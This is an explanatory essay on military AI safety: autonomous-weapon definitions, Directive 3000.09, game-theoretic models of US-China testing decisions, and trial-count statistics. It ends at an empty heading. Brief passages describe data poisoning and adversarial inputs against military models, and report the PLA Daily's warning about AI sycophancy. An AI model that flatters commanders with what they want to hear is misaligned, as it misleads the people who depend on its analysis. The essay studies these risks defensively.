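# Military AI safety measures that rivals want for their own reasons

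## What militaries mean by reliable and controllable AI

Military AI safety measures are the tests, limits and controls that armed forces apply to AI systems to make them do what commanders intend. Examples include a trial on a firing range and a rule that a drone must break off its attack when it strays outside its assigned area. The United States and China are both building AI into their armed forces. Proposals to make this less dangerous often ask both governments to accept a shared limit, which each can suspect will hurt it more than its rival.

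Some safety measures don't require an agreement between rivals. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Defense Department to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps combat veteran, questioned the haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) first asked how the new policy would prevent friendly fire against American troops. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he also warned that an accident could lose the United States its access to foreign bases, and that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to bring about that loss. These risks give the United States reason to act even without an agreement with China. A safety measure is self-interested, in this sense, when its benefits to the military that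 adopts it outweigh its drawbacks, whatever a rival does.

Practices that each military wants anyway may become common ground between rivals. That depends partly on which systems people have in mind and partly on whether the two sides mean the same thing by words such as "controllable".

### Four kinds of system

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s.

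Analysts disagree about whether newer weapons count as autonomous. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack targets even where jamming cuts off radio control. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Russia has come closest, but nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. The same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The CSIS standard is a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS and decides how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon pick its target and attack, which the simple Harpy arguably does.

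A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can circle an area before diving into a target. In earlier versions, a person flew it and chose the target, and the onboard guidance could then pursue that target even if the radio link failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, puts fire-and-forget missiles in the same class.

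The line between the two classes is blurry. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a specific formation of enemy tanks that a scout plane spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack looks semi-autonomous because a person selected the formation. But if the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, Just Security argues, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, since they would then be making the judgment that the operator was supposed to have made. The same hardware can also fall into either class. Anduril, an American defense company, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission while a person only supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A rival could not tell from the airframe which way its owner runs it, and that will be a problem for any agreement that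 depends on the difference.

Decision-support systems give commanders analysis, target recommendations or options, but do not themselves use force. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a program of record in March 2026. People still decide what to strike, but they may not have long to do it, a concern raised at a September hearing in Washington and reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The CSIS paper proposes that any software able to select targets and direct weapons against them should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The proposal follows the logic of the Pentagon's definition, which is based on the operator's role rather than what the system is made of. It would also bring a great deal of command software under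 rules that officials wrote with drones and missiles in mind.

The last category is general-purpose models, which can write text and code for anyone, as used by military staffs. The best-known case is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, because of a dispute over its use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Staff work is usually more routine. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon began a pilot program in October that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information. The dispute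 shows why general-purpose models are hard to categorize, since the same model might both summarize reports and feed a targeting system.

### Four properties, and a drone that has only some of them

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the update to the weapons policy. It is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires every AI system that US national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines all four words.

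Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to "take corrective action as needed".

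A system can be reliable without being robust. For example, an army might buy a small attack drone that recognizes tanks by camera. In the dry, open country where the maker tested it, the drone picks out the tank 99 times in 100, so it is reliable under those conditions. But when the army sends it to a town under snow, it mistakes a snowplow for a tank. The drone is not robust, though the figure of 99 in 100 still holds for dry, open country.

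An operator watching the video feed sees the snowplow and calls the drone off. The drone is not robust, but here being controllable makes up for that. If the enemy then jams the radio, the drone recognizes tanks exactly as well as before, but nobody can watch or correct it.

The drone is steerable if its developers can retrain it to follow the army's priorities, such as attacking air-defense launchers first and leaving ambulances alone. A steerable drone may still have poor aim. Unlike control, which acts from outside on whatever the system does, steering changes the system's own behavior. This distinction matters most for large AI models, which get much of their behavior from training and comparatively little from rules that an engineer could read and edit.

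Radio jamming is a practical problem for drones. The CSIS paper calls the link to a human operator the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share, since most of them are useless without it. An army can fix this by giving the drone more autonomy, but the drone will then keep fighting when no one can correct it. Militaries want reliability and robustness in any case. They also want controllability, but in a drone war, keeping it may mean losing more drones to jamming.

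The definitions also set no thresholds, so "a level of performance" could be high or low. The four properties mainly describe whether a weapon works. They don't cover whether its objective is lawful or sensible, which the White House addresses separately by requiring that systems comply with law and policy.

### The Chinese formula

Chinese officials use a shorter phrase, saying that AI should be "secure, reliable and controllable" (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). The State Council, China's cabinet, used it in its 2017 national AI development plan, and a close variant appears in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Both texts are about AI in general, and unlike the American memorandum, neither defines each word.

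Two of the three words have obvious American counterparts. The third, *anquan*, covers both safety (the system does no accidental harm) and security (no outsider can break into it), and translators choose between the two. The phrase has no separate word for robustness or steerability, though "reliable" could be read to include robustness. On the surface, the two governments want much the same thing.

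"Controllable" also has a meaning that has little to do with accidents. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has long suggested equipment that does not depend on foreign suppliers. In the American memorandum, the White House expresses a similar concern by ordering agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces rely on. Washington and Beijing could therefore both endorse controllable AI while each meant keeping the other out of its systems. Their common ground is the narrower meaning, that a commander can see what a system is doing and stop it.

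### Directive 3000.09

The American policy that Trump ordered updated is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued that November. Its stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that "could lead to unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that commanders or operators did not intend. As the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time, the causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyberattack. The Pentagon adopted this language of accident prevention with no treaty in view.

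The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and using weapons that act without a human in the loop, and it requires senior officials to approve many of them before development and again before fielding. It does not ban such weapons, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though people often think it does.

The department made a minor change to the directive in 2017 and replaced the whole text on 25 January 2023. The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) also found that the new text clarified the directive and changed little of substance. Another reason for the update was bureaucratic,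 as Kahn had explained before the rewrite, because the department's rules require a directive approaching its tenth anniversary to be updated or canceled.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. On a plain reading, that leaves out most decision-support software and the general-purpose models that staff officers use, even though the 2026 memorandum requires those to be reliable and controllable too.

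The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and as of early December it is unclear whether the Pentagon has published the update. Just Security still treated it as pending in late July, and no confirmation either way has emerged since. Until a newer text is confirmed, the 2023 version is the one to go by. Trump's order also requires the department to review the directive every year, where the old rule allowed it a decade. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued its work on autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo gives a new Autonomous Warfare Command until 1 October 2027 to reach its first operational capability.

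### Cooperating, and conceding

"Cooperation on military AI" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. Suppose the United States and China both fly armed autonomous drones over the South China Sea.

Two rivals might agree that neither will keep more than 200 drones in a particular area. This is arms control, which limits forces, and each side will want some way of checking that the other complies. They might instead tell each other in advance where the drones will fly, and open a telephone line for when something goes wrong. These are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make it less likely that one side misreads the other but don't reduce either fleet. A third possibility is parallel practice without agreement, in which each side builds its drones to break off an attack if they leave their assigned area. Neither has promised the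 other anything, but both want to avoid a stray drone starting a war.

Directive 3000.09 is an example of parallel practice, since the United States wrote it for its own forces. But the United States also published it, which gives rivals some idea of what to expect, and that is one purpose of a confidence-building measure. In 2022, Kahn described it as still one of very few public national policies on autonomous weapons.

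Whether a measure counts as a concession depends on what the side adopting it loses. The most obvious loss is capability. A drone that must turn back at a boundary cannot chase a target across it, which matters only if its commander would ever have wanted it to. A side can also lose time, because testing and senior review delay a weapon. The CSIS paper warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine.

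Third, a military could lose secrets. If the army with the imaginary tank-hunting drone shared its test results, its enemy would learn that the drone works poorly in snow and could wait for snow before moving its tanks. DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming even about its procedures for applying the directive to particular weapons.

A government can also lose standing by seeming to give in or by accepting a text that its rival wrote. The White House memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Chinese officials who signed an American document on human oversight might seem to be admitting to the accusation, even if the PLA already did everything the document asked. A joint statement may therefore be unacceptable even if it takes away no capability, while a quiet exchange of test methods could protect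 both governments' standing but reveal too much. Parallel practice avoids most of the loss of secrets and standing because neither side has to show or sign anything. For the same reason, it gives each side little evidence of what the other is doing.

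## Why a military might adopt safety measures without an agreement

Rival militaries will adopt similar safety measures without an agreement only if each has its own reasons to test and control its AI. The most obvious reason is that soldiers don't want to be killed by their own weapons. When a drone mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, the army that launched it suffers the loss, regardless of what the enemy has promised.

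A military might also test its AI systems so that commanders know when to trust them. A commander who doubts a system will leave it unused, which wastes the money spent on it. Officers can also trust a system too much and accept its recommendations without checking them, a habit researchers call automation bias. Testing helps with both problems because it shows where the system fails. For example, an army that knows its tank-hunting drone fails in snow can still use it confidently when there is none.

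A military also has to expect the enemy to tamper with its AI systems or try to fool them. The enemy might put false examples into the data that trains a model, or disguise a launcher with a pattern that the model misreads. As a rivalry worsens and a government comes to expect war, it has more reason to check whether its drones are easy to fool, so competition can encourage care as well as carelessness.

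Governments also want their forces to fight only on orders. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2024) cites Mao Zedong's dictum that "the party controls the gun" and suggests that PLA commanders may hesitate to rely on AI so opaque that they can't be sure they control it.

But political control can also be a reason to take people out of the chain. Stokes allows that Chinese leaders might trust programmable machines more than people. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, likewise argues that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could use AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal ones. This is a realistic possibility. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that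 five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone, after investigations that reached its vice chairman in January 2026. A leader in Xi's position may want weapons that obey Beijing, which a commander in the field may not be able to overrule. Of the four reasons, political control is the weakest basis for common ground with the United States.

### Evidence from Chinese military experts

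For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, then closely analyzed the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 were by people who had other affiliations or listed none. The articles were for Chinese defense experts, so the writers had little reason to misrepresent their views to foreigners.

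Their worries closely match the private reasons. They fear that untrustworthy systems could attack friendly forces and civilians, or start and escalate wars. They expect soldiers who distrust a system to use it badly or not at all. Several warn about adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and about enemies contaminating training data. Some add that a military may not know whether an enemy is already inside its networks.

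The experts also generally regard testing as essential but complain about its state in China. They cite missing standards, high costs, and the impossibility of trying an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. China also has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data to train AI on, and its exercises are tamer than real fighting. Bresnick judges the experts' concerns about untrustworthy AI to be "largely in line" with the Pentagon's.

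Bresnick's findings are good evidence that Chinese specialists know the dangers, but weaker evidence about what the PLA does. Bresnick does not claim that the authors have influence, and many of them have no access to secret programs. Censorship may also have removed some views. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, which is reasonable but involves some guessing. Most of the authors still want China to build these weapons, since they see AI as a chance to overtake the United States.

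A more recent and more official sign appeared on 9 June 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" to PLA operations. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. For example, if a commander who already favors a landing at dawn asks a sycophantic model to compare the options, it finds reasons for dawn and plays down the alternatives. The *PLA Daily* article traced the problem to training methods that reward models for pleasing people, and warned of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

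Western writers have the same worry. Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examined sycophancy in military targeting and planning software. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Defense One, 2026) argued that the Pentagon's rush to deploy language models could worsen human judgment.

Lim, who searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles, points out that the newspaper prints nothing without authorization, so its contents show what the institution is willing to commit to, not what officers privately believe. On that reading, the commitment to human command has grown. Articles giving the commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. But Lim's method counts phrases, and an army can repeat a phrase without testing its systems or otherwise acting on it.

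### A game with two states

Testing takes time, and a rival that skips it may field its weapons first. A simple game with invented numbers can show when a military's own reasons for adopting safety measures are enough to outweigh this risk.

Two states are each about to field an armed drone. Each must decide whether to test it fully or skip the tests, without knowing what the other will do. Testing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. An accident does 50 units of harm to the drone's owner and 30 to the rival, since a stray attack might hit the rival's ships or start a fight that neither side wanted. Testing therefore reduces expected harm by 0.08 × 50 = 4 units for the state that does it and by 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 units for its rival.

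If both states skip testing, each gets 0. If both test, each gets 4 from its own testing and 2.4 from its rival's, minus 1 for the delay, for a total of 5.4. If only one tests, the delay and the disadvantage of fielding after its rival both reduce its payoff. The state that skips testing gets the 2.4 from its rival's testing plus a lead worth *g*.

The outcome depends on *g* and on how much a state loses by testing when its rival does not. In each table below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

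### When each side tests whatever the other does

Suppose testing alone costs 2 and the lead is worth 2.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5.4, 5.4 | 2, 4.4 |
| A skips | 4.4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A gets 5.4 by testing and 4.4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 0 by skipping. A should test either way, and so should B. With these numbers, testing is a self-interested measure in the strict sense.

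An agreement to test would not change what either state does, but the two could still trade information that makes their tests better or cheaper. Stokes recommends that Washington and Beijing exchange selected information about their testing processes. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly proposes exchanges on safety principles and best practices, which Xiao considers areas of low sensitivity.

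### When each side tests only if the other will

Now suppose testing alone means a loss of 5, perhaps because war looks close and a few months' delay would be dangerous. The lead is still worth 2.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5.4, 5.4 | −1, 4.4 |
| A skips | 4.4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A still prefers to test if B does, but if B skips, A loses by testing and would rather skip too. There are therefore two stable outcomes: both states test, or both skip.

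Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a Stag Hunt, after a story from Rousseau. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used it to explain how states that want the same thing can still fail to get it. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave has good reason to leave first.

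A should test only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing gives A an average payoff of 5.4*p* − (1 − *p*), and skipping gives it 4.4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half.

An agreement can supply that confidence, and it needs no penalties, because a state that expects its rival to test gains nothing by skipping its own tests. But a promise alone does little to reassure a rival. Even a state that plans to skip testing is better off if its rival tests (4.4 instead of 0), so it would make the same promise as an honest state. To reassure its rival, a state has to do something harder to fake, such as letting the rival watch a trial.

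There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player could choose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. Each unsafe move increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

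The same experiment gives less support to the private-benefit argument, which depends on people taking more care when an accident would harm them more. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and players often chose the unsafe move even at 90 percent. That comparison was planned in advance, while the finding about opponents came from exploratory analysis. Defense ministries have more time and staff than someone playing a game, so neither result applies directly to them.

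A state can sometimes do without reassurance if it can reduce what it loses by testing alone. In this game, once that loss falls below 4, each side tests whatever the other does. Jervis makes the general point that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on its first suspicion. Quicker tests would reduce the loss, and so would a large enough military lead. American officials who want to field AI faster are in effect arguing that the United States has no such margin.

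### When both sides skip and both lose

Finally, keep the cost of testing alone at 5 but make the lead worth 5 as well.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5.4, 5.4 | −1, 7.4 |
| A skips | 7.4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now A and B each do better by skipping testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and get 0, when they could have had 5.4 each by testing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will test gains even more by skipping. An agreement here has to restrain both states, so each must be able to detect and punish the other's cheating.

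Repeating the choice can give both states a reason to keep testing. Suppose they face it every year, and each will stop testing for good if the other skips once. A state that skips gains 2 in the first year (7.4 instead of 5.4) but loses 5.4 in every year after that. Continuing to test is therefore worthwhile if a state values next year's payoff at 27 percent or more of this year's. That threshold is low, but it assumes that each side can see what the other did, and a skipped software test leaves little trace. It also assumes that the states will face the choice again next year, which a government may doubt if it expects to win a war with its lead.

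Models of technology races give similarly gloomy results. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each competitor can cut safety to go faster, which encourages the others to do the same. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) derives how far competitors' behavior can depart from the common interest. If skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast, its formulas imply that everyone does better with precautions once the risk of disaster passes about 33 percent, but that competitors who copy whatever succeeds settle on precautions only above about 78 percent.

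Governments can also talk themselves into this position. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covers what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommends that Britain build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

### Which game the United States and China are in

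Nobody has measured these numbers for real weapons, and they surely differ from one safety measure to another, but the game's thresholds still show what to look for. A state will test alongside a rival that tests if the lead from skipping is worth less than 3 (the 4 it gains in safety minus the 1 it loses to delay). It will test alongside a rival that skips if it loses less than 4 by testing alone. A week-long check that prevents friendly fire probably meets both conditions, while a year of trials for a drone swarm that might decide a battle over Taiwan may meet neither.

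*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models handle conflicts of interest, makes a similar distinction. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt and races for capability as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its example of a Prisoner's Dilemma is a negotiation over limits on autonomous weapons. By this classification, agreeing on how to test a drone should be easier than agreeing on whether to have one. But testing can also become a Prisoner's Dilemma if the delay gives the other side a large enough advantage.

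The two states may also be in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Its outcomes include counterparts to all three tables, plus a lopsided one in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Racing was most tempting when the two were nearly level. The stakes in the model are far higher, and a disaster ruins both sides, whereas a military accident usually does the most harm to the weapon's owner. Still, the lopsided outcome is easy to imagine with drones, and it would frustrate the more careful side.

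*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, published in 1983, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of cooperation between states. The objection is fair, because real militaries can choose how much to test and don't know each other's payoffs. These games help distinguish the purposes an agreement might have to serve, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will choose.

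### Whether the easiest agreements are worth having

If the two sides can most easily agree on measures that each would take anyway, the agreement may be close to worthless. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) raised this problem about treaties in general. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little, since states mostly keep their agreements even without it. Downs and colleagues replied that states mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn.

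An agreement's depth can be measured by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need more enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating is punished for two periods, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

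The criticism applies fully to an agreement between states that would both test anyway, since its depth is zero. It is much weaker when each state will test only if the other does. If both have skipped testing because they suspect each other, an agreement that persuades them to test raises each side's payoff from 0 to 5.4 and still needs no enforcement. Diplomats who want agreements that change behavior without enforcement should therefore look for measures that each side wants but is afraid to take alone.

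Even states that would test anyway can gain from an agreement, because each ignores the harm its accidents do to the other. In the game, a state's testing is worth 2.4 to its rival, but the state doesn't count that benefit in its own decision. This matters when a state is deciding how much to test, but not when its only choice is between full testing and none.

Suppose a further round of tests would cut a state's accident risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. The lower risk is worth 0.5 to that state and 0.3 to its rival, but the state loses 0.6 by running the tests, so it has no reason to run them alone. If both states run the extra round, each gains 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2. Once they agree to do so, however, each can gain 0.1 by secretly dropping the tests, since it saves 0.6 and gives up only 0.5. Even states that would take other safety measures without an agreement therefore face a small Prisoner's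 Dilemma over measures that are worthwhile only when the rival's benefit is counted.

The PLA also wants to fix its sycophantic software to avoid losing battles. The United States wants this too, because a Chinese commander whose software exaggerates the odds of victory is more likely to start a war.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies developing a dangerous technology and finds that they can hold back more easily if they give any weight to society's losses. Rival militaries are less likely than companies to consider losses to others, and a government that welcomes its rival's losses will not pay for extra safety tests at all. Fear of retaliation partly makes up for this. If China would hit back after a stray American drone sank one of its ships, the United States would also suffer losses, so it has its own reason to run the tests.

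## Testing and evaluating military AI

Testing a military AI system involves a series of steps spread over months or years, and a military can do some of them well and others badly. Official texts call this series test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Verification checks that engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks that a system built to that specification is useful for the job. A game-theoretic model of two states can simplify testing to one decision that cuts the risk of an accident by a fixed amount.

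### From the requirement to the firing range

Before an army buys a tank-hunting drone, planners write the requirements it will be tested against, based on what commanders want, where they expect to fight and what the law of war allows. One requirement might be that the drone recognize a tank from two kilometers away, in rain or snow, and mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank no more than once in 1,000 sightings. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that testing can help the US military use AI in line with the law of armed conflict. But testers can only check a legal duty if it is written in measurable terms. If the planners forget about snow, the drone can pass every later test and still attack a civilian vehicle when it snows.

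The developers then collect images, train the recognition model on most of them and set the rest aside for testing. They should label the images and record where each one came from. Pictures of enemy tanks in wartime conditions are scarce, and *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a list of recommendations for testers, warns that an enemy may deliberately prevent developers from collecting them. Developers may then have to add synthetic data, such as computer-generated images of tanks. A model trained on these may learn quirks of the graphics that real tanks don't have.

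Testing the model by itself is comparatively cheap. Engineers run it on the images they set aside and measure its error rate in each kind of condition. An overall average can hide failures in rare conditions. If 100 of 10,000 test images show snow, a model that gets every snow image wrong and everything else right still scores 99 percent. The score will also be too high if the training images included near-copies of the test images, because the model has partly memorized the answers.

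Next the engineers install the model in the drone and look for faults where the parts meet. The camera may blur at full speed. The flight software may use a target position that is two seconds old, and a moving truck will no longer be there. Neither fault shows up when engineers test the parts separately. Simulation lets them try thousands of flights cheaply, but a simulator contains only the hazards its programmers thought of, so the engineers also have to compare some simulated flights with real ones.

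Soldiers then take the drone to a range and use it against colleagues who play the enemy, jam its radio and put out decoys. These trials should show how the drone and its crew perform together, and in which conditions commanders should leave it on the ground. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on the technology rather than on how it fits together with its operators. A drone might correctly mark the snowplow as a doubtful target, but an operator with four seconds to decide might still approve the attack.

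Trials can also be too easy, for instance if the manufacturer's engineers fly the drone or the mock enemy uses last year's jammers. Even the results of a good trial are wasted if only the testers see them. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, 2024), a report on a panel at a military AI summit in Seoul, calls for ways to share results with the people who use a system or decide on its use.

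### After the drone reaches the troops

Test ranges don't fully reproduce battlefield conditions, so the army has to keep checking how a weapon performs after deploying it. It collects mission records and compares them with the test results to look for a falling hit rate or conditions that nobody tested. This is hard with a drone that blows itself up, because the explosion destroys its records. If the enemy has also jammed the radio, the army may never learn what the drone hit.

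Suppose the army does learn about the snowplow, and the developers retrain the model on winter images. The testers then have to find out what else has changed. The new version may recognize snowplows but be worse at telling ambulances from army trucks. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, warn that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can also take longer than building the next.

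Wood and Hamilton would let defense companies bring in legal and operational advisers so that review runs alongside development. This would probably catch some mistakes while they are still cheap to fix, but an army would still need just as many trials before it could trust the drone.

### How many trials are enough

If an army wants to show that its drone works at least 99 percent of the time, ten successful flights in a row are weak evidence. A drone that works only 90 percent of the time would also succeed ten times in a row in about one attempt out of three.

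More generally, if each trial succeeds with probability *R*, and one result has no bearing on the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. The army wants *n* to be so large that a drone with reliability *R* or worse would very probably have failed at least once. If it wants to be confident to degree *C*, the chance of a lucky run must be no more than 1 − *C*:

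*Rⁿ* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials, which the army rounds up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

To show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, the drone must complete 299 trials without a failure, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1. Showing 99.9 percent reliability with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials. At two trials a day, the army would need about five months to show 99 percent reliability and just over four years to show 99.9 percent.

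Even a drone that exceeds the army's requirement can easily fail such a test. A drone that fails an average of once in 200 flights has half the failure rate the army allows, but only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. The army could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but the test would then need 473 flights.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Three hundred flights over the same ten tanks in the same week are not, since whatever makes the drone fail on Monday morning will probably still make it fail that afternoon. In the extreme case, all the flights on a given day succeed or fail together, and ten days of flying count as only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that reliability is at least 74 percent, at the same 95 percent confidence.

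Trials of military AI must resemble wartime conditions. Suppose a drone works 99.9 percent of the time on dry ground and 60 percent of the time in snow. If one mission in ten takes place in snow, it is about 96 percent reliable overall. But if the enemy discovers the weakness and moves its tanks only when it snows, the same drone is only 60 percent reliable. Testers can't treat battlefield conditions as random, the way bridge engineers can treat wind, because an enemy looks for the conditions they missed.

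Red teams, which play the enemy, can find some of these weaknesses before a real enemy does. But their results can't be used in the formula, because the teams look for failures instead of sampling typical missions. If a team finds nothing in a month, the drone may be good, or the team may not have thought of the right attacks.

Strictly speaking, every software update restarts the count of trials, because earlier trials tested a different system. An army that retrains its model monthly and flies two trials a day gets about 60 trials of each version, enough to show 95 percent reliability. Testers can reuse some old evidence if they know an update left part of the system unchanged. That is easier with ordinary code than with a neural network, because retraining a network can change all of its behavior at once. The Pentagon's developmental testing office acknowledges on its page *Developmental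 Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

### What a proof can and can't replace

For ordinary code, developers can use formal verification instead of running more trials. They state a property mathematically, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and a computer checks a proof that the property holds for every permitted input. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one operating system.

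AI has made formal proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, in which engineers feed a program many random inputs to see whether it breaks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests. They rule out crashes and memory errors for all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip running Linux.

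Proving that code has no memory errors is useful to a military because attackers often exploit such errors to break into devices. An army could also try to prove that its software follows safety rules, for example that a drone never arms its warhead when its computed position is outside the assigned area. But that proof covers only the computed position, so if the enemy feeds the drone false satellite signals, it can arm its warhead over a village while its code works exactly as proved.

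Proof helps least with recognizing targets, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a tank. Engineers can prove that a drone's software carries out the model's calculations correctly and never crashes. The drone that attacked the snowplow may have done its calculations correctly, but its model had learned the wrong thing from its training images. Researchers can sometimes prove narrower claims, such as that small changes to a picture won't change the model's answer, but that answer may be wrong. Testers still need trials to find out how often the drone picks the right target.

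### What Directive 3000.09 requires

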